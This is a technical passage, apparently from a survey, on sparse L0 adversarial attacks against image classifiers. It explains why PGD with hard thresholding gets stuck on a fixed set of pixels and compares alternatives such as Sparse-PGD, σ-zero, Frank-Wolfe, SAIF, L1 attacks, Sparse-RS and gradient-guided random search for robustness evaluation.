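gᵢ = 0 for every changed entry i, and η|gⱼ| ≤ m for every unchanged entry j.

The first part holds because the step would otherwise change an entry that the projection keeps. The second part prevents any unused entry from exceeding the smallest used entry in magnitude. If the perturbation changes fewer than k entries, the whole gradient must be zero, because the projection has room to keep any entry that moves.

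Pixels that are already perturbed have an advantage because the PGD update penalizes squared distance from the current perturbation. Replacing a change of δᵢ in one entry with a change of t in another moves the perturbation by a squared distance of δᵢ² + t², so the update penalizes undoing the old change as well as making the new one.

Croce and Hein chose a large step, at least for adversarial training. On CIFAR-10 it was 30000/255, or about 118, divided among 3,072 entries in proportion to the size of their gradients, so the average entry moves by 0.038. An unused entry needs at least 0.42% of the total gradient, about 13 times the average share, to displace an entry that has a change of 0.5 and a zero gradient. Some entries may well have that much, so PGD₀ does not necessarily get stuck at once, but most unused entries move too little to displace such an entry.

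### Pixels held at their limits

The limits on pixel values can make the chosen pixels even harder to replace. Suppose a chosen pixel is already at its limit, with a change of 0.5, and the gradient step adds another 0.3 in the same direction. The proposed change is 0.8, which is clipped back to 0.5, so the gain is 0.5 × (2 × 0.8 − 0.5) = 0.55. An unused pixel that the step changes by 0.6, within its limits, has a gain of 0.6² = 0.36. The projection therefore keeps the first pixel, although it cannot move any farther and the second has a gradient twice as large.

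Without the outward push, the first pixel's gain would be 0.25 and the second would replace it. In general, the gain of a pixel held at its limit is δᵢ² + 2η|δᵢgᵢ|, so the unusable part of the step still increases the pixel's gain.

This is partly reasonable, because the outward gradient shows that removing the change would lower the loss. If η = 1, the linear model predicts that removing the first pixel's change lowers the loss by 0.15 and changing the second pixel raises it by 0.36, for a net gain of 0.21. The distance penalty for the swap is (0.25 + 0.36)/2 = 0.305, which is larger than that gain. A step about 35% longer would produce the swap, provided that the second pixel can change by about 0.81.

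When the projection also enforces the pixel range, the attack can stop even if some changed entries have nonzero gradients. For it to stop, each changed entry must either have a zero gradient or be at a limit of the range with its gradient pointing outward, and no unchanged entry may have a larger gain than any changed one.

### Longer steps can prevent settling

A longer step makes it easier for new pixels to enter, but also for good ones to leave. Take k = 1 and the loss

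L(δ) = −½(δ₁ − 0.5)² − ½(δ₂ − 0.6)²,

with textbook gradient steps and no pixel range. The best perturbation is (0, 0.6), with a loss of −0.125. The best one that uses the first entry is (0.5, 0), with a loss of −0.18. At (0.5, 0) the gradient is (0, 0.6), so the attack can stay there whenever η is at most about 0.83. Between 0.83 and 1.2, the best perturbation is the only fixed point.

When η is above 1.2, even the best perturbation is unstable. With η = 1.5 and a start at (0.5, 0), the attack moves to (0, 0.9) and then alternates between (0.75, 0) and (0, 0.9) forever. If it stores its best point, it returns a loss of −0.17, which is better than the frozen perturbation but worse than the optimum.

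The useful interval of step sizes is easy to compute here because the loss is quadratic. For a network, the interval would depend on the image and the current support, and it may not exist.

### The same algorithm in sparse estimation

PGD with hard thresholding has a longer history in signal processing and statistics, where it is called iterative hard thresholding. There it is usually used to recover a vector with few nonzero entries from a limited number of measurements, for example by minimising ‖Aδ − b‖², where the matrix A describes the measurements and b holds their results. As before, let f be the function to minimise, which for an attack is the negative of the loss.

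The strongest guarantees rest on two assumptions about f. Restricted strong convexity requires a constant μ > 0 such that

f(q) ≥ f(p) + ∇f(p) · (q − p) + (μ/2)‖q − p‖²

for all p and q with few nonzero entries. Restricted smoothness requires the opposite inequality with a larger constant β in place of μ. Between sparse points, f must therefore curve upwards at least as fast as one parabola and at most as fast as another. The word "restricted" matters because a problem with fewer measurements than unknowns always has directions in which f is flat. The assumptions can still hold if every such direction involves many entries.

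Jain, Tewari and Kar (2014), in *On Iterative Hard Thresholding Methods for High-dimensional M-Estimation*, proved what the algorithm achieves under these assumptions. Write r = β/μ, and let k′ be a smaller budget with

k ≥ 32r²k′.

With step size 2/(3β), iterative hard thresholding with budget k gets arbitrarily close to the best value of f among vectors with k′ nonzero entries. The number of steps grows in proportion to r and the logarithm of the required precision. The proof does not need f to be convex. Earlier guarantees for such algorithms required r to be below a fixed constant, at best 3, a condition that fails when two variables are strongly correlated.

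The comparison with a sparser optimum comes from a property of hard thresholding. Suppose the proposal u has n entries. Keeping the k largest leaves a squared error equal to the sum of the n − k smallest squares. Any vector with k′ nonzero entries has an error of at least the sum of the n − k′ smallest squares. The shorter list omits the largest of these squares, so its average is no higher, and

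error with k entries ≤ (n − k)/(n − k′) × error with k′ entries.

If k′ = k, the factor is 1, which only restates that the projection is a nearest point. The proof uses at most 2k + k′ entries at a time, so with k = 32k′ the factor is at most 33/64, or about half. Hard thresholding, unlike a convex projection, can move a point away from the optimum, and making k larger than k′ compensates for this.

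Liu and Barber (2019), in *Between hard and soft thresholding*, showed that some loss of this kind is unavoidable. For a proposal z with projection p, they consider

(q − p) · (z − p) / ‖q − p‖²

and take its largest value over all z and all q with at most k′ nonzero entries. On a convex set the angle condition keeps this quantity at or below zero. The algorithm is certain to do at least as well as the best vector with k′ entries only if the largest value is at most 1/(2r).

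For k = k′ = 1, the points z = (1, 1), p = (1, 0) and q = (0, 1) give ½. The condition then requires r = 1, so f must curve equally in all sparse directions. For any larger r, Liu and Barber construct functions on which the algorithm can stop at a point worse than the best one within the same budget. They also show that thresholding rules between hard and soft have better worst-case guarantees.

Because of the constant 32, Jain and colleagues' theorem guarantees almost nothing at the budgets common in attacks. With 24 changed entries and r = 1, it covers k′ up to 24/32, which is less than one, so it guarantees only that the attack's output is about as good as the clean image. Even if 24 colour pixels count as 72 free entries, the theorem compares the output with the best change of only two entries, and once r exceeds 1.5, it again compares the output with the clean image.

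### Weaker conditions, and how the step size enters them

Without restricted strong convexity, we can still describe the points where the algorithm may stop. *Sparsity Constrained Nonlinear Optimization* (Beck and Eldar, 2012) defines three conditions for an L0 budget with no limits on pixel values.

- Basic feasibility requires a zero gradient on the support, or everywhere if the vector uses fewer than k entries.
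- L-stationarity is the fixed-point condition for frozen supports given above, with L = 1/η.
- A coordinate-wise minimum is a point where f cannot fall by replacing one nonzero entry with another, whatever value the new entry takes.

A global minimum always satisfies the first and third conditions. It also satisfies the second if f has a smooth gradient with constant β and η < 1/β, a result that *A First Course in Sparse Optimization* (2026) restates. *On nondegenerate M-stationary points for sparsity constrained nonlinear optimization* (2019) repeats Beck and Eldar's view that basic feasibility is quite weak, because many non-optimal points satisfy it.

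On the L0 set, unlike on a convex set, whether a point is a fixed point of PGD can depend on the step size. For each basic feasible point with full support, Beck and Eldar define a stationarity level as the largest gradient magnitude outside the support divided by the smallest perturbation magnitude inside it. PGD with step size η can stop at such a point whenever 1/η is at least this level.

Their five-variable example doubles the function from the earlier problem with ten possible supports. The best point has a stationarity level of 1.25, while the others range from 3 to 62. The following counts show how many of the ten points the algorithm can get stuck at for a given step size.

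| Step size η | Points where the algorithm can stop |
|---|---|
| 1/12 | 4 |
| 1/30 | 5 |
| 1/60 | 8 |
| 1/62 or less | 10 |

The value 1/12 is 1/β for this function. On a convex set, shorter steps only slow the search, but with exact L0 projection they also create more points where it can get stuck.

A second example from Beck and Eldar has two variables, one of which must be zero. The two candidate points have function values of about −5.06 and −0.08. The worse point, at −0.08, is a fixed point only if η is at most 1/196, although the theory allows steps up to about 1/48. Beck and Eldar ran the algorithm from many starting points with η = 1/250 and η = 1/500, and more runs ended at the worse point with the shorter step, 1/500.

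Beck and Eldar also prove that, for η < 1/β, each step lowers f by at least

½(1/η − β) × (squared length of the move).

Since f has a lower bound, the distance between successive iterates must shrink to zero. Replacing one nonzero entry with another moves the iterate by at least the size of the entry it removes. The condition that makes the algorithm converge therefore also makes the support eventually stop changing, unless the smallest nonzero entry shrinks to zero too.

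Once the support stops changing, the search continues in a fixed subspace and can converge quickly. Vu and Raich (2021), in *On Asymptotic Linear Convergence of Projected Gradient Descent for Constrained Least Squares*, give conditions under which the error falls geometrically near a fixed point. The projection must be differentiable both at the fixed point and at the point reached by a gradient step from it, which for hard thresholding excludes ties, and the search must start close enough to the fixed point. A loss curve that levels off quickly is therefore not evidence that an attack has found good pixels.

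Mousavi and colleagues use weaker assumptions on the growth of the gradient. They report a proof that the limit points of their penalty method are basic feasible and also satisfy M-stationarity, a condition that balances the gradient against the directions in which the constraints block movement. Under an L0 budget alone, with all k places in use, M-stationarity also reduces to a zero gradient on the support, so a point with a frozen support can satisfy both conditions. They note that basic feasibility gives no guarantee about the support, and their algorithm tries swapping entries when progress halts.

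Local optimality conditions cannot reliably identify the best set of entries to change. If a perturbation changes all k entries the budget allows, each by at least m, then any allowed perturbation less than m away changes the same entries. The best perturbation for a given set of k entries is therefore a local maximum of the loss if it changes all of them, even when changing a different set would give a much higher loss.

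### Which assumptions a network's loss satisfies

Restricted strong convexity fails for a network with ReLU units and cross-entropy loss. The network divides the space of images into regions where each class score is a linear function of δ plus a constant. Cross-entropy is a convex function of the scores, so within each region the loss is convex in δ and f, its negative, is concave. Two sparse perturbations in the same region therefore violate the required inequality for every μ > 0. The condition also fails if the loss is the highest wrong score minus the correct one, because that loss is convex in each region too.

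This exact argument doesn't apply to networks with smooth units, but a flat loss is still a problem. Where the classifier is almost certain of the correct class, the cross-entropy barely curves in any direction. Any μ that satisfied the inequality there would have to be tiny, which would make r, and therefore the required budget k, very large.

ReLU networks have jumps in slope, so they generally satisfy neither restricted smoothness nor Beck and Eldar's assumption of a smooth gradient. With smooth units, a smoothness constant β exists over the bounded range of valid images, but a β that holds for all of them may require steps so short that nearly every support is a fixed point. Mousavi and colleagues assume a twice continuously differentiable function, which excludes ReLU networks. They also assume symmetric constraint sets, but the valid pixel range around an ordinary image is not symmetric.

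In *Compressed Sensing with Nonlinear Observations and Related Nonlinear Optimisation Problems*, Blumensath (2012) proves that iterative hard thresholding approximately recovers a sparse vector from nonlinear measurements if they are close enough to linear. At every sparse point, the matrix of derivatives must nearly preserve distances between sparse vectors. If it multiplies squared distances by factors between a and b, b must be less than 1.5a. The squared error from linearising the measurements between any two sparse vectors must also be less than a/8 times their squared distance.

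If the class scores are the measurements, a ten-class network cannot meet the distance condition for any budget of six entries or more. The derivatives of ten scores with respect to eleven entries are eleven vectors in a ten-dimensional space, so some combination of changes to those entries leaves every score unchanged to first order. Two perturbations with six changed entries each can differ by such a combination, which makes the lower factor a zero. The comparison is also loose because an attacker has no true perturbation to recover and any misclassification will do.

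PGD₀ differs from the algorithm in these theorems because it divides the gradient by the sum of its absolute values. Its effective step size is therefore η/‖g‖₁, which changes at every iteration and grows as the gradient shrinks. The larger steps can help the attack leave a support on which the gradient is small everywhere, but a convergence proof for a fixed, short step no longer applies.

### Choosing the support is a different problem from projecting

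Hard thresholding can evaluate each entry of a proposal separately, but how much a pixel helps an attack can depend on which other pixels change.

Consider four entries, each of which can rise by up to 0.5, a budget of k = 2, and the loss

L(δ) = 10δ₁δ₂ + δ₃ + 0.5δ₄.

Changing the first two entries fully gives a loss of 2.5, and changing the last two gives 0.75. But the gradient at the clean image is (0, 0, 1, 0.5), so PGD selects the last two. The gradient on the first two remains zero after the last two change, so no step size can make PGD select them. Swapping a single entry does not help either, because the first entry raises the loss only if the second changes too. The attack has reached the equivalent of a coordinate-wise minimum, the strongest of Beck and Eldar's three conditions, but is still far from the best result.

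Even that condition takes a lot of computation to check on an image. With 24 changed pixels out of 1,024, there are 24,000 possible single swaps, and each needs at least one pass through the network and a search over the new pixel's colour. Swapping larger groups of pixels gives far more combinations.

Both Blumensath and Mousavi et al. describe sparse optimisation as NP-hard in general. The hard part is choosing the support for a given objective, not projecting. NP-hardness is a worst-case result, so it does not show that the problem is hard for a particular classifier and image.

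NP-hardness also does not explain why gradient attacks should be weaker under L0 than under L-infinity. Zhong and Liu cite a proof that the min-max problem of robust training is at least NP-complete, and attribute this to the high dimension and nonconvexity of the network's loss. The loss has these same properties under convex budgets, where PGD often works well.

The theory gives a reason to distrust PGD₀ but doesn't predict how often it fails, because the guarantees rest on sufficient conditions and an algorithm can succeed without them. An attack needs only one misclassified point, which a mediocre support may provide, and each random restart gives it another chance at a better support. How much getting stuck matters in practice depends on how much the best loss differs from one support to another. If frozen supports had nearly equal losses, like the local maxima that Mądry and colleagues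 found under L-infinity, getting stuck would hardly matter.

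## Alternatives to projecting the perturbation onto the L0 set

PGD with exact L0 projection gets stuck because each projection erases small changes to new pixels before later steps can add to them. Other sparse attacks accumulate these changes in a separate variable, replace the pixel count with a smoother function, or change whole pixels at once and check the loss. Some of these methods give up a strict limit on the number of changed pixels.

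### Sparse-PGD projects scores instead of the perturbation

Zhong and Liu split the perturbation into a mask m and stored changes w. The mask has a one for each pixel that may change and a zero for every other pixel. The stored changes cover every channel of every pixel, including pixels outside the mask. For pixel i and channel j,

δᵢⱼ = mᵢwᵢⱼ.

The stored changes only have to keep each pixel within its valid range, which is a box constraint, so Sparse-PGD updates them with sign steps and clipping, as in an L-infinity attack. The mask entries must be 0 or 1, so they cannot change gradually. Sparse-PGD therefore gives every pixel a continuous score sᵢ and lets the k pixels with the highest scores change.

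1. Compute the gradient g of the loss with respect to δ at the current perturbation.
2. Move the stored changes by α in the direction of the gradient's sign and clip them to the pixel range.
3. Move the scores by a step of Euclidean length β along their own gradient.
4. Set the mask to one for the k highest scores and to zero elsewhere.
5. Stop if the new perturbation succeeds. If the mask has stayed the same for three iterations in a row, draw new random scores.

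The budget is strict. The mask never has more than k ones, so at most k pixels change, whatever the stored values are.

The gradient for a score is

sig′(sᵢ) · Σⱼ gᵢⱼwᵢⱼ,

where sig is the sigmoid, a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. For a pixel outside the mask, the sum is the rise in loss that the linear model predicts if the attack applies the stored change. The sigmoid preserves the order of the scores, so it has no effect on which pixels enter the mask. Its slope does affect the updates, because it is nearly zero for very high and very low scores, which therefore hardly move.

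In the earlier two-pixel example, k = 1, δ = (0.5, 0) and the gradient is (0, 1). At every iteration, PGD₀ added 0.3 to the second pixel and the projection removed it. If Sparse-PGD starts with scores (0.4, 0) and a stored change of 0.3 for the second pixel, then with β = 0.25 the scores become (0.4, 0.25) after one step and (0.4, 0.5) after two. The second pixel then replaces the first, and Sparse-PGD applies its stored change.

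The mask can still stop changing, because it changes only when the order of the scores changes. Zhong and Liu observe that it usually gets trapped in a local maximum, so they added the restarts. A restart redraws the scores and keeps the stored changes. In adversarial training, the attack runs for only 20 iterations, and frequent restarts would leave too little time to refine a promising mask. They therefore restart after the mask has stayed the same for ten iterations instead of three.

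### The projected and the unprojected gradient

The exact derivative of the loss with respect to a stored change is gᵢⱼmᵢ, which is zero outside the mask. Zhong and Liu use it in one version of the attack, where only the chosen pixels' stored changes move. The other version uses the unprojected gradient,

gᵢⱼ · sig(sᵢ),

which is generally nonzero for every pixel. Since the sigmoid is always positive and the update uses only the sign, the factor sig(sᵢ) does not alter the step. The unprojected version therefore moves every stored change by α in the direction of its gradient, whether or not the pixel is in the mask.

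The following example has three grey pixels of value 0.5, k = 1 and α = 0.1.

| | First pixel, in the mask | Second pixel | Third pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored change | 0.3 | 0.2 | −0.3 |
| Gradient | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Gradient times stored change | 0.03 | 0.16 | −0.18 |
| Stored change after a projected step | 0.4 | 0.2 | −0.3 |
| Stored change after an unprojected step | 0.4 | 0.3 | −0.2 |

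Brightening the third pixel would raise the loss, but its stored change darkens it, so its score falls. With the projected gradient, the stored change stays fixed while the pixel is outside the mask, and the falling score keeps the pixel outside. With the unprojected gradient, the stored change becomes positive after four such steps if the gradient stays the same, and the score then starts to rise.

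The drawback is that the forward and backward passes use different masks. The forward pass applies the binary mask to the perturbation, so a stored change outside the mask has no effect on the loss. The backward pass uses the values sig(sᵢ) instead, as if every pixel were partly switched on, so the resulting update is not the gradient of the loss that the attack evaluates. Zhong and Liu took the idea from methods for pruning neural networks, which learn an importance score for each weight from the whole network rather than the pruned one.

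Both versions have a similar mismatch for the scores. The derivative of top-k selection is zero except where the selection jumps, so an exact gradient would never change a score. The attack therefore leaves the selection out of the backward pass and uses the slope of the sigmoid instead.

Zhong and Liu say the projected gradient is better at refining a given mask and the unprojected gradient is better at exploring. They run the two as separate attacks and count an image as broken if either succeeds.

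### How σ-zero replaces the count

σ-zero, the attack of Cinà and colleagues, has no budget k. It looks for the smallest number of changed entries that causes an error, and makes this number differentiable by replacing it with

Σ δᵢ² / (δᵢ² + σ),

where σ = 0.001. Each entry contributes nearly 0 if its change is tiny and nearly 1 if its change is large.

| Size of the change | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
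|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution to the sum | 0.001 | 0.09 | 0.47 | 0.91 | 0.996 |
| Slope | 2.0 | 16.5 | 16.6 | 1.7 | 0.016 |

The slope is how strongly the sum pushes an entry towards zero. An L1 penalty pushes every nonzero entry equally hard, so it also shrinks the large changes that make an attack work. The σ-zero sum pushes hardest on changes of about 0.02 and has almost no effect on a change of 0.5.

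The push weakens again for entries close to zero, because each then contributes roughly δ²/σ to the sum, as in a squared L2 penalty. Gradient steps therefore leave many entries that are tiny but not zero, and these add little to the sum. For the two perturbations in the first section's table, which change 2 and 100 pixels, the sum is 1.98 and 71.4 respectively. If the 100-pixel perturbation changed each pixel by 0.005 instead of 0.05, the sum would be 2.4, although the count would still be 100.

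σ-zero minimises this sum, divided by the number of entries d, plus a loss term. While the image is correctly classified, the loss term is the correct class's score minus the highest other score, plus 1. Once the image is misclassified, the loss term is zero. The divided sum is always below 1, so every misclassified image has a lower objective than every correctly classified one. The added 1 affects only this ranking, since it is constant and contributes nothing to the gradient.

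### The adaptive threshold

σ-zero removes the tiny entries by zeroing every entry whose absolute value is below a threshold τ. It starts with τ = 0.3 and a step size η = 1. Each iteration has five parts.

1. Compute the gradient of the objective and divide it by its largest absolute entry.
2. Take a descent step of size η and clip to the pixel range.
3. Set entries smaller than τ to zero.
4. Reduce η according to a fixed cosine schedule.
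5. Raise τ by 0.01η if the perturbation succeeds, and lower it by the same amount if it fails.

The attack stores the successful perturbation with the fewest nonzero entries. Suppose the current changes are 0.5, 0.35, 0.31 and 0.2. A threshold of 0.3 removes the change of 0.2. If the perturbation still succeeds, the threshold rises, and after about two more successes it also removes the change of 0.31. If the attack then fails, the threshold falls and the loss term pushes the perturbation back towards causing a misclassification.

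Cinà and colleagues call step 3 an adaptive projection operator, but it selects changes by their size instead of projecting onto an L0 budget. With τ = 0.3, it keeps three of the four changes above, and it would keep none if all four were 0.2. Hard thresholding with k = 2 would keep two of the four, whatever their size.

Nor does it move to the nearest point of any other fixed set. After step 3 every entry is either zero or at least τ in size. The nearest such value to 0.2 is 0.3, whereas σ-zero chooses 0. The operator instead solves a problem with a price for each changed entry:

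minimise ½‖δ − u‖² + (τ²/2) · (number of nonzero entries of δ).

Removing an entry uᵢ adds uᵢ²/2 to the distance term, while keeping it adds a penalty of τ²/2, so keeping it gives a lower total only if |uᵢ| exceeds τ. Raising the threshold after a success therefore increases the penalty for each change, and lowering it after a failure reduces that penalty.

The operator can block new entries much as exact projection does. After the normalisation in step 1, no entry moves by more than η in one step, so an unused entry survives step 3 only if it reaches τ in a single step. At the start η is 1, so the entry with the largest gradient can jump to the end of its range. Once η has fallen below τ, no unused entry can enter, so the set of changed entries can only shrink until enough failures have lowered τ.

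σ-zero does not enforce a budget, because k plays no part in the search. An evaluator with a budget in pixels also has to recount the changes, since σ-zero counts channel values.

### Frank-Wolfe: a linear problem instead of a projection

The Frank-Wolfe method keeps an attack inside a convex set without projecting. At each step it finds the point v of the allowed set S that the linear model of the loss favours most, and moves part of the way there:

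v = the point of S with the largest g · v,

δ ← (1 − γ)δ + γv, with γ between 0 and 1.

Both δ and v lie in S, so when S is convex, the segment between them does too, and the update needs no projection. The method fails on the L0 set because that set is not convex.

Korotkova and Katrutsa (2025) list short solutions to the linear problem for the usual norms in *Empirical evaluation of the Frank-Wolfe methods for constructing white-box adversarial attacks*. If the pixel range doesn't constrain the solution, v is the steepest step of length ε in the given norm, but Frank-Wolfe moves δ towards v instead of adding v to δ.

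Under L1, v puts the whole budget on one entry, so each step adds at most one nonzero entry to the perturbation. With the standard choice γ = 2/(t + 2), where t counts steps from zero, three steps that pick three different entries leave them with one sixth, one third and one half of the budget, in the order they were picked. When the attack also enforces the pixel range, v again spreads over several entries.

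Korotkova and Katrutsa ran ten steps each of Frank-Wolfe and PGD under L1 budgets on a CIFAR-10 network. Frank-Wolfe changed 2.8 of the 3,072 entries on average, and PGD changed 2,957. The difference probably comes more from the step than from the projection. If PGD starts at the clean image and takes a sign step, all entries move equally far. Soft thresholding then shrinks every change by the same amount, so none reaches zero.

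Neither attack was strong in this test. At the largest L1 budget, 64/255 (about 0.25), Frank-Wolfe lowered the network's accuracy from 94.4% to 92.1% and PGD lowered it to 94.2%. The usual budget of 12 is almost 50 times as large, so the sparsity figures do not apply to ordinary L1 evaluations.

Korotkova and Katrutsa also report much shorter running times for Frank-Wolfe, and they motivate the method by the computation that the L1 projection requires. But in their timings, the fast gradient sign method, which takes one step and needs no L1 projection, took about 154 milliseconds per image, while a single Frank-Wolfe step took 1.3 milliseconds. Most of the gap must therefore come from something other than the projection, such as how the implementations batch images. In Croce and Hein's timings, the exact L1 projection added little running time.

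### SAIF and its fractional mask

*SAIF* (Imtiaz, Kohler and colleagues, 2022) applies Frank-Wolfe to a sparse attack. It also represents the perturbation as a mask times a set of changes, but the mask entries can take any value between 0 and 1, as long as they sum to at most k. A separate L-infinity budget ε limits the changes. Both constraint sets are convex, so Frank-Wolfe can optimize over each one.

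The linear problem for the mask has a simple solution: a one for each of the k entries with the largest positive gradients, and a zero for the others. If fewer than k gradients are positive, the solution has fewer ones. For the changes, the solution is ε times the sign of the gradient. SAIF moves the mask and the changes towards their solutions by the same fraction,

1 / (2ʳ√(t + 1)),

and increases r until the step improves the objective.

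This mask can shift weight gradually from one pixel to another, which the L0 set does not allow. But a gradual shift can also change more than k pixels. For example, if k = 1, the mask is (1, 0) and the linear problem's new solution is (0, 1), a step halfway toward that solution gives (0.5, 0.5). This mask still sums to 1 but changes two pixels.

The surplus persists because each later step multiplies the weight of an abandoned entry by one minus the fraction, which shrinks the weight without reaching zero. After twenty steps with a fraction of 0.2, about 1.2% of the weight remains. If changes may cover the whole pixel range, that can still amount to three levels on the 0–255 scale of an 8-bit image.

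SAIF therefore strictly enforces the limit on the sum of the mask but not on the number of changed entries. Imtiaz and colleagues report success rates for perturbations with at most k nonzero entries, though their printed algorithm has no step that makes the mask binary or removes surplus entries. Evaluators who rerun the attack should count the changed entries in the final image, remembering that SAIF counts channel values.

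A variant of Frank-Wolfe with "away steps" can remove a poor earlier choice entirely by moving directly away from it. Korotkova and Katrutsa tested this variant under L1 and found almost no difference in accuracy or in the number of changed entries. Fewer than three entries were changed on average, which left little to remove, so a larger budget could give a different result.

Imtiaz and colleagues prefer Frank-Wolfe to PGD partly because projection tends to leave the perturbation on or near the boundary of the allowed set, which they associate with worse solutions. This reason is doubtful because the L1 attacks that projected and then clipped were weak partly because their perturbations ended up too far inside the allowed set. For nonconvex losses, the guarantee that Imtiaz and colleagues cite covers only local solutions, and in SAIF these solve the relaxed problem, which allows fractional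 masks. Zhong and Liu report that SAIF also gets trapped in poor local optima.

### L1 as a substitute for L0

An attacker can also drop the mask and limit the L1 norm of the perturbation itself. The L1 ball is convex and has a fast exact projection, and the resulting perturbations are often sparse.

An L1 constraint can favor sparse perturbations because of the corners of the set it allows. If pixel values aren't limited to their valid range, this set is the L1 ball, and the whole budget is used on one entry at each corner. A convex function, including any linear one, always has a maximum over the set at a corner. The cross-entropy is convex in the perturbation δ within a region where a ReLU network's scores are linear, so if one such region contained the whole ball, some best perturbation would change a single entry. When pixels must stay in their valid range, the corners have more changed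 entries, but at most one of those entries stops short of its limit.

An L1 ball with a radius of 12 extends over many such regions, and across their borders the benefit of a change can level off. Take the loss

L(δ) = 2δ₁ + 2δ₂ − δ₁² − δ₂²

and an L1 budget of 1. Putting the whole budget on one entry gives a loss of 1, and splitting it evenly gives 1.5. The best perturbation is then as spread out as it can be. For CIFAR-10, a budget of 12 is almost enough to change every channel value by one 8-bit level, so the budget itself does nothing to rule out dense perturbations.

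The sparsity of the perturbation also depends on the search. In *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary ℓp Norms in Adversarial Attacks*, Duhme, Eilers and Jiang (2026) compared L1-APGD with an adaptive Frank-Wolfe attack. The Frank-Wolfe attack works only for p above 1, so they ran it with p = 1.01 to approximate p = 1. They used nine network architectures and four image datasets, and chose each budget so that the attack reduced accuracy to a third of its clean value.

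L1-APGD changed more pixels than the Frank-Wolfe attack on most models, with and without adversarial training. Its perturbations were also less sparse on two measures of how unevenly a perturbation distributes its total change. Averaged over models and datasets, both measures peaked near p = 1.3 instead of at p = 1, where the sparsest results would be expected in theory. Duhme and colleagues conclude that sparsity depends on the optimisation algorithm as well as the norm.

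The comparison does not isolate the effect of the algorithm, because the constraint sets differ slightly, and the linear problem at p = 1.01 has an unusual solution. In that solution, an entry's size is proportional to the 100th power of its gradient until it reaches its pixel limit. An entry whose gradient is 80% of the largest one gets a change about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ times as large, which is lost to rounding when added to a mid-range pixel value in 32-bit arithmetic. Each Frank-Wolfe step therefore changes only the entries with the largest gradients, whereas L1-APGD begins by changing a fifth of all entries and reduces that number in later steps.

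On adversarially trained transformers, attacks with p near 1 changed almost the whole image. Duhme and colleagues take this as a sign that adversarial training is particularly effective against sparse attacks. The attacks may also have missed sparse perturbations because they did not look for them. For a given total change, an L1 budget does not favor changing fewer pixels.

An L1 attack does not enforce an L0 budget at any stage. The attacker can keep only the k largest changes at the end, but the search optimized their values with the smaller changes still in place.

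### Sparse-RS tries whole pixels

Random search needs neither a gradient nor a projection. It proposes a change, evaluates the network, and keeps the change only if the loss improves. It can easily enforce any limit, even when the allowed set is irregular, because it only has to generate proposals that satisfy the limit. Croce and colleagues built Sparse-RS this way.

For an L0 budget of k pixels, Sparse-RS starts with k random pixels and sets each channel of each one to 0 or 1 at random, so a changed pixel always has one of eight extreme colours. At every iteration it restores some of the chosen pixels to their original values, replaces them with the same number of unused pixels, and gives the new ones random extreme colours. It keeps the new set if this lowers the margin, which is the score of the correct class minus the highest other score. A negative margin means the image is misclassified.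 The share of pixels it replaces shrinks over time, which serves the same purpose as a shrinking step size.

The attack enforces the budget strictly by always selecting exactly k pixels. To limit the number of changed channel values instead of pixels, Croce and colleagues treat the colour image as a greyscale image with three times as many pixels.

The support cannot freeze in this attack as it does under PGD₀. The attack compares complete perturbations, so a new pixel does not have to outgrow an old one through small steps. The attack can even find pairs of pixels that help only together, like the first two entries in the earlier example with the loss 10δ₁δ₂ + δ₃ + 0.5δ₄. But random proposals rarely include such a pair. If two of an image's 1,024 pixels may change, randomly replacing both selects a particular unused pair about once in 520,000 attempts.

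Keeping only improvements makes a blind search far faster. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) illustrates this with a simple model. An image has 1,024 pixels, 50 of them are helpful and lower the margin equally, and the attack needs 10 of these among its 20 changed pixels. Drawing a fresh random set each time succeeds about once in 70 million attempts. Swapping one random pixel at a time and keeping every improvement takes about 300 steps on average, because the search never has to find the same helpful pixel again.

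### Proposing with the gradient and accepting with the loss

The same paper uses this model to motivate an attack called Gradient-guided Random Search (GRS). It works like Sparse-RS, except that the gradient influences which pixels it proposes and which colours they get. It still accepts or rejects each proposal based on the true margin.

The paper treats every pixel attack as a method for proposing changes and a rule for accepting them. Sparse-PGD uses the gradient to propose changes and accepts all of them, even when the loss gets worse. Sparse-RS accepts only changes that improve the loss, but it does not use the gradient to propose them.

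For each unused pixel, GRS computes the gain that the linear model predicts for its best extreme colour:

Σⱼ |gᵢⱼ|γᵢⱼ,

where γᵢⱼ is again the room in the direction that helps the attack. The exact L0 projection approaches the same ranking when the step size becomes very large, but it always takes the top k. GRS draws pixels at random, with probabilities proportional to exp(z/T). Here z is the score in standard deviations above the mean, and the temperature T controls how closely the draw follows the ranking. With T = 4, a pixel four standard deviations above the mean is 2.7 times as likely as an average one. With T = 1, it is 55 times as likely.

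One step consists of the following.

1. Draw unused pixels to add, with T = 4, and give each channel the extreme value that the sign of the gradient favours.
2. Draw the same number of changed pixels to restore, with T = 1, preferring those that the linear model rates as contributing least.
3. Evaluate the network and keep the swap only if the margin falls.
4. If the swap fails, exclude all the pixels involved from further proposals until a swap succeeds or too few pixels remain.

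Like Sparse-RS, GRS replaces many pixels at first and only one or two later. It selects exactly k pixels at every step, so it always stays within the pixel budget. Each step requires a forward and a backward pass, as in Sparse-PGD, so GRS is a white-box attack.

### How far the gradient can be trusted for a whole pixel

The case for this design rests on the size of the steps. When an L0 attack sets a pixel to an extreme colour, each of its C channels can change by up to 1. If λ limits how fast the gradient changes with that pixel's values, the linear model's error is at most

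(λ/2)‖v‖² ≤ λC/2,

where v is the change to the pixel. In an L-infinity attack, shorter steps shrink the corresponding error. A full change to a pixel has a fixed size, so its error stays large wherever the loss is strongly curved.

The paper measures this error during searches by adding each unused pixel and comparing the true change in margin with the prediction. The correlation between the predicted and true changes was between 0.10 and 0.28 on nine robust CIFAR-10 models, and between −0.21 and 0.04 on five ImageNet models. On two of the ImageNet models, the top 0.1% of candidates were predicted to lower the margin by 0.07 to 0.08 on average, but adding them raised it by 0.02 to 0.05.

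The gradient predicted the effect of removing a pixel from the attack better than the effect of adding one. On the four robust ImageNet models, the rank correlation between predicted and actual effects was 0.63 to 0.65 for removing a pixel and 0.06 to 0.12 for adding one. This difference explains the two temperatures. Scores for new pixels on these models also have extreme outliers, so on three of the models, a draw with T = 2 or less would effectively choose among very few of the about 50,000 pixels.

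In an ablation where GRS accepted every proposal, the share of images that withstood the attack rose by 9 to 29 percentage points. This is strong evidence that GRS needs its acceptance rule, but weaker evidence about Sparse-PGD, whose updates follow the gradient much more closely. GRS deliberately makes loose, partly random proposals because it can reject the bad ones, so without rejection it is close to a random walk.

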